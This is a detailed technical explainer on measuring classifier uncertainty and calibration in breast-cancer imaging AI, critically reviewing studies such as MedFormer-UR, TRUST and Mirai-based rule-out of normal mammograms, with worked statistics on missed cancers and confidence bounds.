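A classification network outputs one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by their total. Logits of 2 for benign and 0 for malignant give probabilities of 88% and 12%. The larger probability is the network's confidence, and low confidence is the simplest measure of uncertainty. Entropy is another, but with two classes it ranks cases in the same order, because both depend only on how far the probability is from 50%.

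These confidences are often too high. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, traced this partly to training, because a network that already labels nearly every training image correctly can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. They measured the gap between confidence and accuracy with expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, they sorted cases into bins by confidence, took the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the differences, weighted by the number of cases. If a model is right on 80 of 100 cases at 90% confidence and on 58 of 100 at 60%, the differences are 10 and 2 points and the ECE is 6%. A large network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes had an ECE of 16.5%.

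The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number, *T*, that researchers fit on held-out cases. With *T* = 2, the logits above become 1 and 0, and the confidence drops from 88% to 73%. Temperature scaling cut the photograph network's ECE to 1.3% without changing any of its labels.

With two classes, temperature scaling doesn't change how the cases rank by certainty either. It shrinks every gap between logits in the same proportion, so a clinic that defers the least certain 30% of cases would defer the same women before and after scaling. Scaling matters when the rule uses a fixed probability, such as dismissing exams below a 0.1% risk.

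### Dropout passes and ensembles

Other methods compare several answers to the same image. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on after training and runs each image through the network perhaps 20 times. The prediction is the average of the outputs, and their spread indicates how much the answer depends on which units are on.

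Suppose ten passes give a 10% probability of cancer and ten give 90%. The average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each single pass has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The difference of 0.53 bits is called the mutual information, and it measures how much the passes disagree. If all 20 passes had given 50%, the average would have the same entropy but the mutual information would be zero, as expected for an ambiguous image of a familiar kind.

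A deep ensemble measures disagreement among separate networks of the same design, each trained from a different random starting point. Training several networks multiplies the computation needed. *Lost in the Folds* (2026) cites evidence that ensembles are often better calibrated than dropout and often perform better on unfamiliar images.

Neither method reliably detects unfamiliar images, though. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, compared six methods on artificial two-class data. All six were reasonably well calibrated on cases like the training data, but none of the deep-learning methods, which included ensembles and dropout, consistently became more uncertain on cases far from that data. The researchers used only three datasets and warn against generalising from them.

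### Counting evidence

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, proposed a way to get an uncertainty score from a single pass. Their network outputs an amount of evidence for each class, which is zero or more. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is. If *S* is the sum of these parameters and *K* the number of classes, then

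- the probability of a class is its parameter divided by *S*;
- the uncertainty is *K* / *S*.

*S* is therefore the total evidence plus the number of classes, and a network with no evidence has an uncertainty of 1. The table shows the calculation for a benign-or-malignant decision.

| Case | Evidence: benign, malignant | Parameters | *S* | Probability of cancer | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
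| No evidence | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Weak evidence | 3, 1 | 4, 2 | 6 | 33% | 0.33 |
| Strong but mixed | 79, 39 | 80, 40 | 120 | 33% | 0.017 |
| Strong and one-sided | 117, 1 | 118, 2 | 120 | 1.7% | 0.017 |

Softmax probabilities alone could not distinguish the case with weak evidence from the one with mixed evidence. Ideally, an image from an unfamiliar X-ray machine would produce weak evidence, and an amorphous cluster of calcifications would produce strong but mixed evidence. But a system that deferred only when evidence was weak would still decide the mixed case, and it would be wrong one time in three if its probabilities were right.

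Sensoy and colleagues designed a loss to train the network to estimate the evidence. It penalises the gap between the probabilities and the true label, the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, and any evidence for wrong classes. When they rotated a handwritten "1", an ordinary network labelled it "2" with high confidence at some angles, while the evidential network became more uncertain.

Critics doubt that the resulting number measures a lack of knowledge. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) showed that many versions of the method train the network towards a spread that does not depend on the amount of training data, so the uncertainty stays above zero even with unlimited data. They argue that these networks work better as detectors of unfamiliar inputs.

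### How MedFormer-UR uses its uncertainty

Sibhai and colleagues started from MedFormer, a vision transformer that represents an image as a grid of small regions, called tokens, and updates each one using information from selected others. They added a small network that outputs benign and malignant evidence for every token. The model uses this evidence to compute the token's uncertainty by the formula above.

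The uncertainty then controls a side branch that proposes corrections to each token, meant to bring out fine texture and edges. The model multiplies each correction by a learned mask, by 1 minus the token's uncertainty, and by 1 − *β* × the average uncertainty of the image, where *β* is the routing strength. With *β* = 0.8 and an average uncertainty of 0.5, the last factor is 0.6. Under the paper's formulas, the token-level factor still applies when *β* = 0, although the paper describes this setting as having no uncertainty-guided routing. To classify the image, the model compares its tokens with prototypes, which are learned reference patterns for each class.

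The paper's training objective combines an ordinary classification loss, a mask loss and a prototype loss, but omits the evidential loss that Sensoy and colleagues used. The evidence affects training only by scaling corrections up or down. Since the uncertainty depends only on the total evidence, the model could swap its benign and malignant evidence without changing the loss. It is hard to see why this uncertainty should track how much support there is for a diagnosis, although it may still be useful as a learned way of scaling corrections.

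### Fifteen routing strengths

Sibhai and colleagues tested 15 values of *β* on CBIS-DDSM, using 20 dropout passes per image to measure discrimination and calibration. The best overall was 0.8, which gave an AUC of 0.755 and an ECE of 0.069, compared with 0.727 and 0.184 for the original MedFormer. For abstention, they reported the accuracy after withholding the most uncertain 10%, 30% and 50% of cases, and the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). The AURC is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. The medians in the last row are calculated from the paper's figures.

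| Model | AUC | ECE | AURC | Accuracy at 90% coverage | At 70% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MedFormer | 0.727 | 0.184 | 0.213 | 68.0% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| MedFormer-UR, *β* = 0.8 | 0.755 | 0.069 | 0.181 | 69.1% | 75.1% | 79.8% |
| MedFormer-UR, *β* = 0.85 | 0.702 | 0.156 | 0.287 | 65.9% | 69.6% | 72.7% |
| MedFormer-UR, median of 15 settings | 0.729 | 0.127 | 0.216 | 67.8% | 72.4% | 77.3% |

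Withholding uncertain cases clearly improves accuracy, and it helps the original model about as much as the new ones. The accuracies at half coverage fit a test set of 704, the number of lesion outlines in the official test split, so half coverage means 352 decisions. The original model got 279 of them right and the best new model got 281. The best new model therefore still made 71 errors, about one in five, and the paper doesn't report how many were missed cancers.

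Choosing *β* = 0.8 also makes the method look better than it is, because the team picked that value after seeing the results for all 15. At the typical setting, the AUC and the accuracies after abstention are about the same as the original's or slightly lower. Nine of the 15 settings had a worse AURC than the original. The gains were clearer in accuracy on all cases and in calibration. Accuracy on all cases rose from 61.9% to a median of 65.6% and was higher at every setting, while calibration improved at 11 of the 15. But more than half of the best setting's gain in ECE was already present at *β* = 0.

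Raising *β* from 0.8 to 0.85 took the AUC from the joint best of the series to the worst. A slight change to one multiplier in a finished network should shift its results gradually, so jumps like this suggest that each setting was a separate training run with its own random start. The 15 AUCs have a mean of 0.730 and a standard deviation of 0.015. If *β* made no difference, chance alone would typically put the best of 15 about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, at 0.757, which is close to the reported best of 0.755.

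Some routing strengths may really work better, however. The three lowest calibration errors came at 0.7, 0.75 and 0.8, and so did the three lowest AURCs. If the order were random, the best three of 15 settings would be neighbours only about 3% of the time. Training each setting several times would help settle this, but the paper reports no repeat runs or confidence intervals. It also does not apply temperature scaling to the original model, which might have achieved much of the calibration gain with almost no effort.

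Some of the figures can't all be right:

- The settings 0.3 and 0.85 have identical values for all four calibration measures, to four decimal places, yet their accuracies are 67.5% and 64.9%. One row is probably a copying error.
- At *β* = 0.55, the paper gives an accuracy of 68.8% on all cases and 59.3% at 90% coverage. Even if every withheld case had been a correct one, the accuracy on the rest could not have fallen below 65.3%. The two figures must come from different sets of predictions, or one is wrong.
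- A summary table gives the AUC of 0.755 as the result for *β* = 0, but the detailed table has 0.727 there.

### Why better calibration can leave the same errors in place

The typical setting improved calibration by about a third but did not improve abstention. This can happen because calibration depends on whether the confidences are right on average, while abstention depends on whether wrong answers have lower confidence than right ones. Two classifiers that each get 70 of 100 cases right can therefore be equally well calibrated but differ in how much abstention helps.

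- Classifier A has a confidence of 70% on every case. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence gives no reason to defer one case before another. If it withholds 30 cases at random, about 30% of the remaining answers will still be wrong.
- Classifier B has a confidence of 99% on its right answers and 98% on its wrong ones. Its ECE is about 29%, which is dreadful, yet withholding the 30 least confident cases removes every error.

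Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, found that temperature scaling consistently lowered the ECE of image classifiers but left their abstention largely unchanged. Ensembles of five networks improved abstention the most. Averaging several networks can change how cases rank by confidence, and abstention depends on that ranking. In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), the method with the best calibration usually made abstention worse. That method rounds confidences to about ten values, so many cases tie and cannot be ranked for deferral.

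Rare conditions make the average even less informative. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) studied models that predict 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from chest X-rays and health records. The main model had an ECE of only 2.1%, but its average AUC fell from 0.739 on all cases to 0.705 when averaged over different levels of abstention. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE slightly but didn't change the AUC under abstention. Giving the rarer positive cases more weight in training worsened the ECE to 4.9% but improved the AUC under abstention to 0.764.

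The likely reason is that a patient who has a rare condition but gets a low probability of it looks like a confident negative. The model misclassifies that case instead of deferring it, while the many true negatives keep the average calibration error low. The same problem is more extreme in breast screening, but it is hard to see in CBIS-DDSM because nearly half of the dataset's cases are malignant.

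Several measures test the order directly:

- The AUC for errors is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Classifier A scores 0.5 and classifier B scores 1. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) reports it alongside the AURC.
- The AURC mixes ordering with plain accuracy. If two models defer at random and have error rates of 20% and 30%, their AURCs are 0.20 and 0.30, although neither can order its cases at all.
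- The excess AURC corrects for this by subtracting the AURC that the same model would have if it deferred all its errors first.
- The area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) uses the share of all cases that the model both decides and gets wrong. This gives less weight to results at very low coverage, where the model decides only a handful of cases.

Researchers also need to show how uncertain these figures are. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) gives confidence intervals for both the AURC and the AUGRC, and its main uncertainty measure was not chosen by its performance on the test images. MedFormer-UR would be easier to judge if it were evaluated the same way. But all of these measures normally count a missed cancer and a false alarm as one error each. For screening, the most useful addition would be a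 count of the cancers that the AI called benign instead of deferring to a clinician.

### Masses that radiologists had left open

Chegini and Mahloojifar had a model decide cases on which radiologists had not made a decision, in a sense reversing the usual arrangement. They trained VGG16, an older image network, with dropout in its final layers on cropped images of masses from CBIS-DDSM, resized to 224 × 224 pixels. They averaged the outputs of repeated dropout passes to get a probability of cancer and used its entropy as the uncertainty score.

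They then converted entropy into BI-RADS categories. A benign prediction with an entropy of about zero becomes category 2; one up to 0.14 bits becomes category 3, one up to 0.47 bits 4A, and anything higher 4B. A malignant prediction becomes 4C above 0.29 bits and category 5 below that. These limits correspond to the BI-RADS probabilities of 2%, 10%, 50% and 95%. With two classes, the predicted label and the entropy together determine the average probability exactly, so the team could have used that probability directly, and disagreement between dropout passes has no separate effect on the category.

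The conversion also assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, which the paper doesn't test. The paper's examples of errors include cancers that the model placed in the benign range, from category 2 up to 4B. A cancer in category 2 has near-zero entropy, so a rule that defers uncertain cases would not send it to a radiologist.

The comparison with radiologists also needs care. For masses that radiologists had put in category 5, the paper reports an F1 score of 59% for the model and 48% for the radiologists. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct, and the team averaged the scores for the benign and malignant classes. Radiologists have by definition called everything in category 5 malignant, so they score zero on the benign class and can't exceed 50% overall. In terms of accuracy, the radiologists were right for 93% of these images and the model for 85%.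 In category 3, the radiologists were right for 94% and the model for 79%.

The result most relevant to deferral comes from the 29 test images that radiologists had left in category 0, meaning they wanted more imaging. The model classified 22 correctly, an accuracy of 76%. It flagged all three malignant images and cleared 19 of the 26 benign ones. Calling all 29 benign would have been 90% accurate but would have missed all three cancers, so the model's detection of them matters more than its overall accuracy.

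Three out of three is compatible with almost any useful level of sensitivity. The 95% confidence interval runs from 29% to 100%, and a model that finds only half of all cancers would catch three in a row one time in eight. The other categories give a better idea of this model's sensitivity. Across them, it found 107 of 144 malignant images, or 74%, and at that rate it would catch all three about 41% of the time. It missed 28 of the 69 malignant images in category 4, where radiologists were suspicious but not sure.

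Even these numbers may overstate the model's performance. The team used both views of each breast as separate samples, so the three malignant images could show only two cancers. They also chose VGG16 as the best of 13 networks, and its accuracy in that comparison (74.5%) is nearly the same as its total over the test categories (74.9%), which suggests that they chose it using the test images. A test would need at least 29 cancers, with none missed, to show with 95% confidence that a model finds at least 90% of cancers. At the rate in this category 0 group, that would take about 280 such images.

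## TRUST: dismissing normal exams when cancer is rare

CBIS-DDSM contains almost as many cancers as benign lesions, but a screening programme finds only about 6 cancers in 1,000 exams. A network that calls every screening exam normal is right 99.4% of the time, and ordinary training can lead a network to do this. Researchers avoid the problem by training the network on a much higher proportion of cancers than occurs in screening, which inflates its estimates of risk.

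TRUST, which Shafie and colleagues published in September 2026, is a method for training a network to dismiss normal exams when cancer is rare. It provides a "certificate", an upper limit on the share of dismissed exams that contain cancer. On one Canadian collection, TRUST dismissed about a fifth of the exams, including apparently only one of the 119 with cancer. This result is promising, but the collection has too few cancers for the certificate to show that dismissal is safe.

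### Making rare cancers count

A network adjusts its weights after each small batch of exams. A random batch of 80 exams from a screening programme has a 62% chance of containing no cancer, in which case the network learns only to lower its scores. The three common remedies all distort the network's predicted probabilities.

- Balanced sampling fixes the share of cancers in each batch, by repeating cancers (oversampling) or leaving out normal exams (undersampling). TRUST puts 20 cancer images and 60 others in every batch, so the network learns to expect cancer in 25% of images.
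- Class weights multiply the loss on each cancer by some number *w*. The network then does best by giving odds of cancer that are *w* times too high. At a 0.6% cancer rate, a weight of 55 has the same effect on probabilities as filling a quarter of each batch with cancers.
- Focal loss gives less weight to easy cases. If *q* is the score for the correct class, the loss is −(1 − *q*)<sup>γ</sup> log *q*, where γ is usually about 2. A case with *q* = 0.9 then counts for 1% of its ordinary loss and one with *q* = 0.5 for 25%, so the many obvious normals fade into the background.

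Focal loss distorts probabilities less obviously than the other two. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved that the scores that minimise it are not the true probabilities, and that the top score is too low whenever it is between 50% and 100%. With two classes, that covers nearly every case. For γ = 2, their result implies that a cancer score of 10% corresponds to a true chance of only 0.26%. The ranking of cases is unchanged, and the paper gives a formula for recovering the true probabilities.

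Rebalancing may not help much. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, trained clinical risk models on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients, with and without balancing the two classes. Balancing never improved the AUC, lowered it by at most 0.01, and generally made calibration worse. Many researchers would not notice the worse calibration. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of a popular method that creates artificial rare cases by blending real ones, found no calibration measure in any of the 71 empirical studies it examined. But most of this evidence comes from tables of patient data. There is a more practical reason to rebalance when a network learns from images in small batches, which is to include some cancers in each batch.

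Another option is to add real cancers from other collections. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, tried this with the Newfoundland and Labrador collection, NLBS. Trained on NLBS alone, their model had an AUC of 0.737. When they added cancers from CBIS-DDSM, from a Chinese collection or from both, the AUC on the same test exams fell to between 0.620 and 0.644.

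All the normal exams in that experiment came from NLBS, so every foreign image showed a cancer. The team prepared every image the same way, but a classifier using the same image features could still tell the three collections apart almost perfectly. The model had probably learned to recognise foreign images, which does not help it find cancers in Newfoundland.

### Turning a score back into a probability

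When researchers change only the proportion of cancers, they can undo the distortion with Bayes' rule. The odds of cancer, given an image, are the odds before anyone looks at the image multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often such an image comes from a cancer than from a healthy breast. Balanced sampling changes the first factor and leaves the second alone. So:

true odds = odds from the score × (real prior odds / training prior odds)

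When 25% of training exams are cancers, the prior odds are 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.333. At a prevalence of 0.6%, they are 0.006 / 0.994, or 0.00604. The correction factor is the second divided by the first, or 0.0181. A score of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 1, which the correction reduces to 0.0181, a probability of about 1.8%. A score of 0.9 becomes a probability of 14%. Only scores below about 0.05 fall under the 0.1% dismissal threshold from the earlier example.

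Like temperature scaling, this correction keeps the cases in the same order, so it matters only when someone reads the score as a risk or applies Chow's rule to it.

The correction also fails when training changes more than the proportion of positive cases. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that it worked for undersampling but not for SMOTE, because SMOTE's blended cases change what a positive case looks like. TRUST adds another complication because it balances images but makes decisions about exams, using the highest image score in each. Even if every image's probability were correct, the highest of the four would not be the probability that the woman has cancer. Shafie and colleagues therefore treat the outputs only as scores.

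### Two collections with extra cancers

The team tested TRUST on two public collections of digital mammograms. *Full Field Digital Mammography Dataset from a Population Screening Program* (Kendall, Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues, 2024) describes one of them, NLBS, as having a realistic distribution of findings. It has 5,997 exams: 4,332 normal, 1,516 false alarms and 149 cancers. The cancer rate is 2.5%, four times the German rate. Radiologists had flagged 28% of the exams as suspicious, whereas the German programme recalls about 4% of women. NLBS is closer to screening than CBIS-DDSM, but it is very unlikely to be an ordinary run of consecutive exams.

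The other collection comes from the RSNA competition and combines exams from Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and BreastScreen Victoria in Australia. TRUST used the 11,913 exams in the collection's training portion, of which 486 (4.1%) contain cancer. *RSNA Mammography Breast Cancer Detection (RSNA-SMBC) Dataset* (Andriole, Ball and colleagues, 2025) states that the organisers deliberately raised the proportion of exams with cancer in the collection to about five times the population rate.

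Neither collection can show what happens to cancers that radiologists miss. RSNA excludes interval cancers. NLBS counts an exam as normal only if no interval cancer followed for at least two years, and has no separate group for exams where one did. In the UK series from Kilburn-Toppin and colleagues, interval cancers made up 36% of all cancers. Researchers can restore interval cancers to a test set, as a UK team did for *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* by adding known cases until each screening service matched its reported rate.

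Leaving these cancers out understates how many women with cancer the AI would dismiss. The omission matters less for the comparison with current practice, because radiologists missed these cancers too.

### A threshold that moves during training

TRUST recalculates a provisional dismissal threshold throughout training and uses it to raise the scores of cancers. Most systems choose a threshold only after training the classifier. After the image preparation described earlier, TRUST works as follows.

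1. An image network with weights from Mammo-CLIP, a model pre-trained on mammograms and text, turns each image into a list of features. The team keeps this encoder frozen and trains only a final layer, which combines the features into a score from 0 to 1.
2. At the start of each of 20 passes through the training data, the program scores a separate calibration set containing 10% of the exams. It looks for the highest threshold τ at which it can be 95% confident that no more than 1% of the images below τ show cancer. If no threshold qualifies, τ is zero.
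3. During that pass, each cancer image with a score *p* below τ + 0.10 adds a penalty of τ + 0.10 − *p*. If τ is 0.30, a cancer scoring 0.25 adds 0.15 and one scoring 0.45 adds nothing. The program multiplies the average penalty by 0.05 and adds it to two other terms, focal loss and cross-entropy, the standard classification loss.
4. The scores have now shifted, so the program calculates τ again.

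After training, the exam's score is the highest score among its images, so a single suspicious image is enough to keep the exam for a radiologist.

For the main tests, the team divided each collection into five parts and trained five models, so that every exam got a score from a model that had not trained on it. They pooled these scores and used 20% of the exams to choose two final thresholds, one meant to keep 98% of cancers above it and the other 95%. They then applied the thresholds to the other 80% of the exams.

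### What the five versions dismissed

The team compared TRUST with four simpler versions that used the same encoder and splits. One version had the penalty but kept τ at 0.05 throughout. Another added a Brier term, the squared difference between the score and the true label. The table gives the share of exams each version dismissed and, in brackets, the 99% upper limit on the cancer rate among those exams. N/A means the version missed its sensitivity target on the evaluation exams.

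| Training loss | NLBS, 98% target | NLBS, 95% target | NLBS AUC | RSNA, 98% target | RSNA, 95% target | RSNA AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | N/A | N/A | 0.7157 | 7.04% (2.37%) | 13.49% (1.77%) | 0.7219 |
| Cross-entropy + Brier | 12.07% (1.14%) | 12.53% (1.39%) | 0.7148 | 8.96% (1.86%) | 13.42% (1.98%) | 0.7215 |
| Cross-entropy + focal | 10.92% (1.26%) | 16.36% (1.47%) | 0.7146 | 7.48% (2.23%) | 17.82% (1.49%) | 0.7267 |
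| Same, with penalty at fixed τ | 15.45% (0.89%) | 18.55% (1.12%) | 0.7160 | 9.91% (1.69%) | 17.10% (1.56%) | 0.7280 |
| TRUST | 19.74% (0.70%) | 21.70% (0.81%) | 0.7216 | 14.31% (1.06%) | 19.69% (1.28%) | 0.7136 |

TRUST dismissed the most exams in all four comparisons. The team also trained a model on RSNA and tested it on NLBS, using some NLBS exams to set the thresholds. This model dismissed 12.95% of exams at the 98% target (upper limit 1.06%) and 19.87% at the 95% target (upper limit 1.37%). The version with cross-entropy alone did not meet the 98% target and dismissed 13.55% of exams at the 95% target (upper limit 1.77%).

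On RSNA, TRUST had the lowest AUC of the five versions but dismissed the most exams. AUC is a poor guide to how many exams a model can safely dismiss because it averages over every pairing of a cancer with a healthy exam, while safe dismissal depends on the few cancers with the lowest scores. If a model ranks one of 119 cancers at the bottom, moving that cancer to the middle raises the AUC by only about 0.004, but it may let the model safely dismiss 20% of exams instead of almost none.

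Dismissal rates are unstable for the same reason. They can jump when one or two cancers change places, and the paper reports no confidence intervals for these rates or repeat runs with different random splits.

Shafie and colleagues credit the moving threshold for the gain over the fixed one, but the two thresholds may also differ in value. With τ fixed at 0.05, the penalty applies only to cancers that score below 0.15, which are probably few when a quarter of the training images are cancers. The moving threshold follows a 1% limit, which is loose because only 1.25% of NLBS images show cancer, so dismissing images at random would come close to meeting it. This threshold may well settle far above 0.05 and raise the scores of many more cancers. The paper doesn't report its final value. Testing a version with τ fixed at that value would show whether the movement matters.

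A more basic problem is that the figures for exams and images don't agree. TRUST dismisses an exam only if all its images fall below the threshold, and every exam has at least four images. The dismissed NLBS exams at the 98% target should therefore account for at least 17.5% of all images, but the paper reports that only 14.80% of images fell below the same threshold. On RSNA, the minimum is about 12.5% and the reported figure is 11.03%. Either some of these numbers are wrong, or the team used different thresholds for images and exams.

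### One cancer in 947 exams

TRUST dismissed 19.74% of the 4,797 NLBS evaluation exams, which is 947 exams if the figures are taken as they stand. The paper does not give the number of cancers among them, but an upper limit of 0.70% fits exactly one cancer. Dismissing the same number of exams at random would have sent normal letters to about 23 women with cancer.

The observed cancer rate in the dismissed group is then 1 in 947, or 0.11%. The true rate could be higher, and the Clopper–Pearson method calculates how much higher, using the same binomial reasoning as Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure. For a true rate *p*, the chance of finding no more than one cancer in 947 exams is

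(1 − *p*)<sup>947</sup> + 947 × *p* × (1 − *p*)<sup>946</sup>

If *p* is 0.3%, this probability is 22%, so a rate of 0.3% could easily have produced the result. If *p* is 0.70%, the probability is 1%. The 99% upper limit is 0.70% because any higher rate would have produced such a good result less than once in 100 tests.

That limit is higher than the 0.62% cancer rate among all women screened in the German programme, so the certificate alone does not establish that a dismissed exam is less likely to contain cancer than an average one.

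The enriched data partly explain the cancer rate among dismissed exams. That rate is a predictive value, and Trivedi, Vazirabad and colleagues warn in *Open-Source Dataset for the RSNA Screening Mammography Cancer Detection Challenge* that predictive values from an enriched dataset mean little without rebalancing. On NLBS, TRUST dismissed 1 of 119 cancers (0.84%) and 946 of 4,678 exams without cancer (20.2%). At the same rates, among 100,000 exams with 0.6% prevalence, it would dismiss about 5 cancers and 20,100 exams without cancer, so 0.025% of dismissed exams would have cancer.

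Dismissing one cancer out of 119 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 5.4%, again with 99% confidence. At that rate, TRUST would dismiss 33 cancers per 100,000 exams, or 0.16% of the dismissed group. The same calculation for RSNA gives an estimate of 0.06% and an upper limit of 0.15%. The estimates are below the 0.1% dismissal threshold from the cost example, but the upper limits exceed it. This assumes that the healthy exams resemble those in ordinary screening. NLBS has so many false alarms that its healthy exams are probably harder to clear than ordinary ones, so TRUST might do better in practice.

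### Thirty cancers set the threshold

The certificate treats the threshold as given, but on NLBS the team had to choose it using only 30 cancers. Missing one would lower sensitivity to 96.7%, so aiming for 98% meant placing the threshold at the lowest-scoring cancer.

On average, 1 in 31 new cancers (3.2%) will score below the lowest of 30 earlier ones, so this rule's expected sensitivity is 96.8%, not 98%. If the cancers are split into groups at random, the probability of meeting the 98% target on the other 119 cancers is about 49%. For the 95% target, where the rule allows one miss among the 30, the probability is about 43%.

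An N/A may therefore reflect an unlucky split. The versions with and without the Brier term had nearly the same AUC, and nearly the same share of images fell below their thresholds, but at the 95% target one dismissed at least six cancers and the other apparently two. The paper would be more informative if it reported the dismissal rate and the number of missed cancers for every version, including those that did not meet the target.

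Withholding those results also undermines the 99% confidence. If the true cancer rate among the dismissed exams were 0.70%, only 1% of tests would find one cancer or none among them. But the paper reports a result at the 98% target only if the model dismissed at most two cancers. Among tests that meet this condition, about 26% would find one or none.

The pooled scores also come from five models whose 0-to-1 scales may differ slightly, whereas a hospital would install only one model. The exams are not fully independent either, because those in the evaluation group helped train the models that scored other exams. The test from RSNA to NLBS avoids both problems by using a single model trained elsewhere. It is probably the better guide to TRUST's performance, although its thresholds are also based on about 30 cancers.

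More data would help most. The table shows roughly how many dismissed exams a study needs to establish with 99% confidence that the cancer rate among them is below a given limit.

| Limit to prove | If no cancers turn up | If one does | If ten do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 460 | 660 | 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 4,600 | 6,600 | 20,100 |
| 0.05% | 9,200 | 13,300 | 40,300 |

A system that dismisses a fifth of exams would have to process about 46,000 to get 9,200 dismissals. If the true rate of cancer among dismissed exams were 0.025%, those 9,200 would contain two or three cancers on average, so finding none would take some luck. A study designed for that rate would probably need around 40,000 dismissals, and so about 200,000 screening exams, each with enough follow-up to reveal missed cancers.

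### Rule-out thresholds at ordinary prevalence

In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) applied Mirai, an open-source model that estimates the risk of breast cancer within a year, to 114,229 exams from the University of California, San Francisco. Doctors had diagnosed cancer within 12 months of 864 exams (0.76%), including 148 after which radiologists had not recalled the woman.

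The team simulated dismissing every exam below a given score and counted missed cancers in three ways. The gross count includes every cancer that the AI dismisses. The net count excludes those that radiologists had also missed. The adjusted count also subtracts extra cancers that radiologists might find in the remaining exams, when they have fewer to read and cancer is more common among them. The last column below assumes that they would find 30% of the cancers they had previously missed in those exams.

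| Mirai threshold | Exams dismissed | Cancers dismissed | Of these, found by radiologists | Change in missed cancers, with the 30% credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 24,046 (21%) | 17 | 11 | 32 fewer |
| 0.05 | 41,127 (36%) | 49 | 30 | 9 fewer |
| 0.20 | 85,220 (75%) | 223 | 141 | 121 more |

The first row is the closest match to TRUST. With a plain threshold and no special training, Mirai dismissed 21% of exams and kept 98% of the cancers. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the cancer rate among the dismissed exams is about 0.12%, far below TRUST's 0.70%, mostly because the sample is much larger and not enriched for cancer. But the thresholds were not tested on separate exams, and a year of follow-up will miss some cancers that were already present.

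Bernstein and colleagues stress that the 30% credit is hypothetical. Without it, a threshold of 0.05 would lead to 30 more missed cancers, or about 26 per 100,000 women screened, while 2,444 women without cancer would avoid a recall. Experiments with radiologists would need to test whether they find more cancers when reading pre-sorted exams.

The threshold of 0.20 comes from Youden's J, a standard formula that picks the point where sensitivity plus specificity is highest. Because this collection has 131 healthy exams for every cancer, using the formula means accepting one more missed cancer whenever that clears more than 131 additional healthy exams. The earlier example, by contrast, treated one missed cancer as equivalent to 1,000 reads.

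The average cancer rate among dismissed exams can also hide a higher rate among the exams added by raising the threshold. At a threshold of 0.05, the average is 0.12%, but raising the threshold from 0.04 to 0.05 adds 7,561 exams with 18 cancers, a rate of 0.24%. Under Chow's rule, these added exams should go to radiologists if the limit is 0.1%. Accounting for these radiologists' own errors with the formula given earlier raises the limit to about 0.22%. That would still keep the threshold at around 0.04, where the AI dismisses 29% of exams.

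Other simulations found a similar trade-off. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, which used 2,652 exams with an unusually high share of cancers, reported that an AI could dismiss 17% of exams while missing 1% of the cancers, or 47% while missing 7%. WashU Medicine describes a simulation in which dismissing 34.9% of exams missed none of the cancers that radiologists had found. That set of 11,592 exams contained only about 64 such cancers, so the result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate of up to 4.6%.

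A programme could instead assign a value to each outcome, as in Chow's rule and *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (2023). Bernstein and colleagues object, much as Geifman and El-Yaniv did, that such values are hard to set. But any threshold implies a relative weight for missed cancers and saved reads, as Youden's J shows, and stating that weight at least lets people debate it.

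### Conformal risk control

There is also a way to choose a threshold that allows for a small calibration sample from the start. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) describes a method that keeps the expected loss on the next case below a chosen limit, α. For dismissal, the loss can be 1 if the AI dismisses a cancer and 0 if it keeps it, counting only women who have cancer. Following the formula in *Conformal Prediction* (2024), the program then picks the highest threshold at which

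(cancers dismissed in the calibration sample + 1) / (cancers in the sample + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next cancer as a miss. With 30 cancers, the left side is therefore at least 1/31, or 3.2%. A programme that wants to miss no more than 2% of cancers could not dismiss any exams until it had at least 49 cancers to calibrate on. With a limit of 5%, 30 cancers are enough only if the threshold misses none of them, whereas TRUST's rule allowed one miss.

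The guarantee holds only on average over many possible calibration samples. A hospital has just one sample, and the resulting threshold may miss more than α. A Clopper–Pearson limit applies to one fixed threshold with a stated confidence, so it needs more data. Both, like Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound, fail if the population or the X-ray machine changes.

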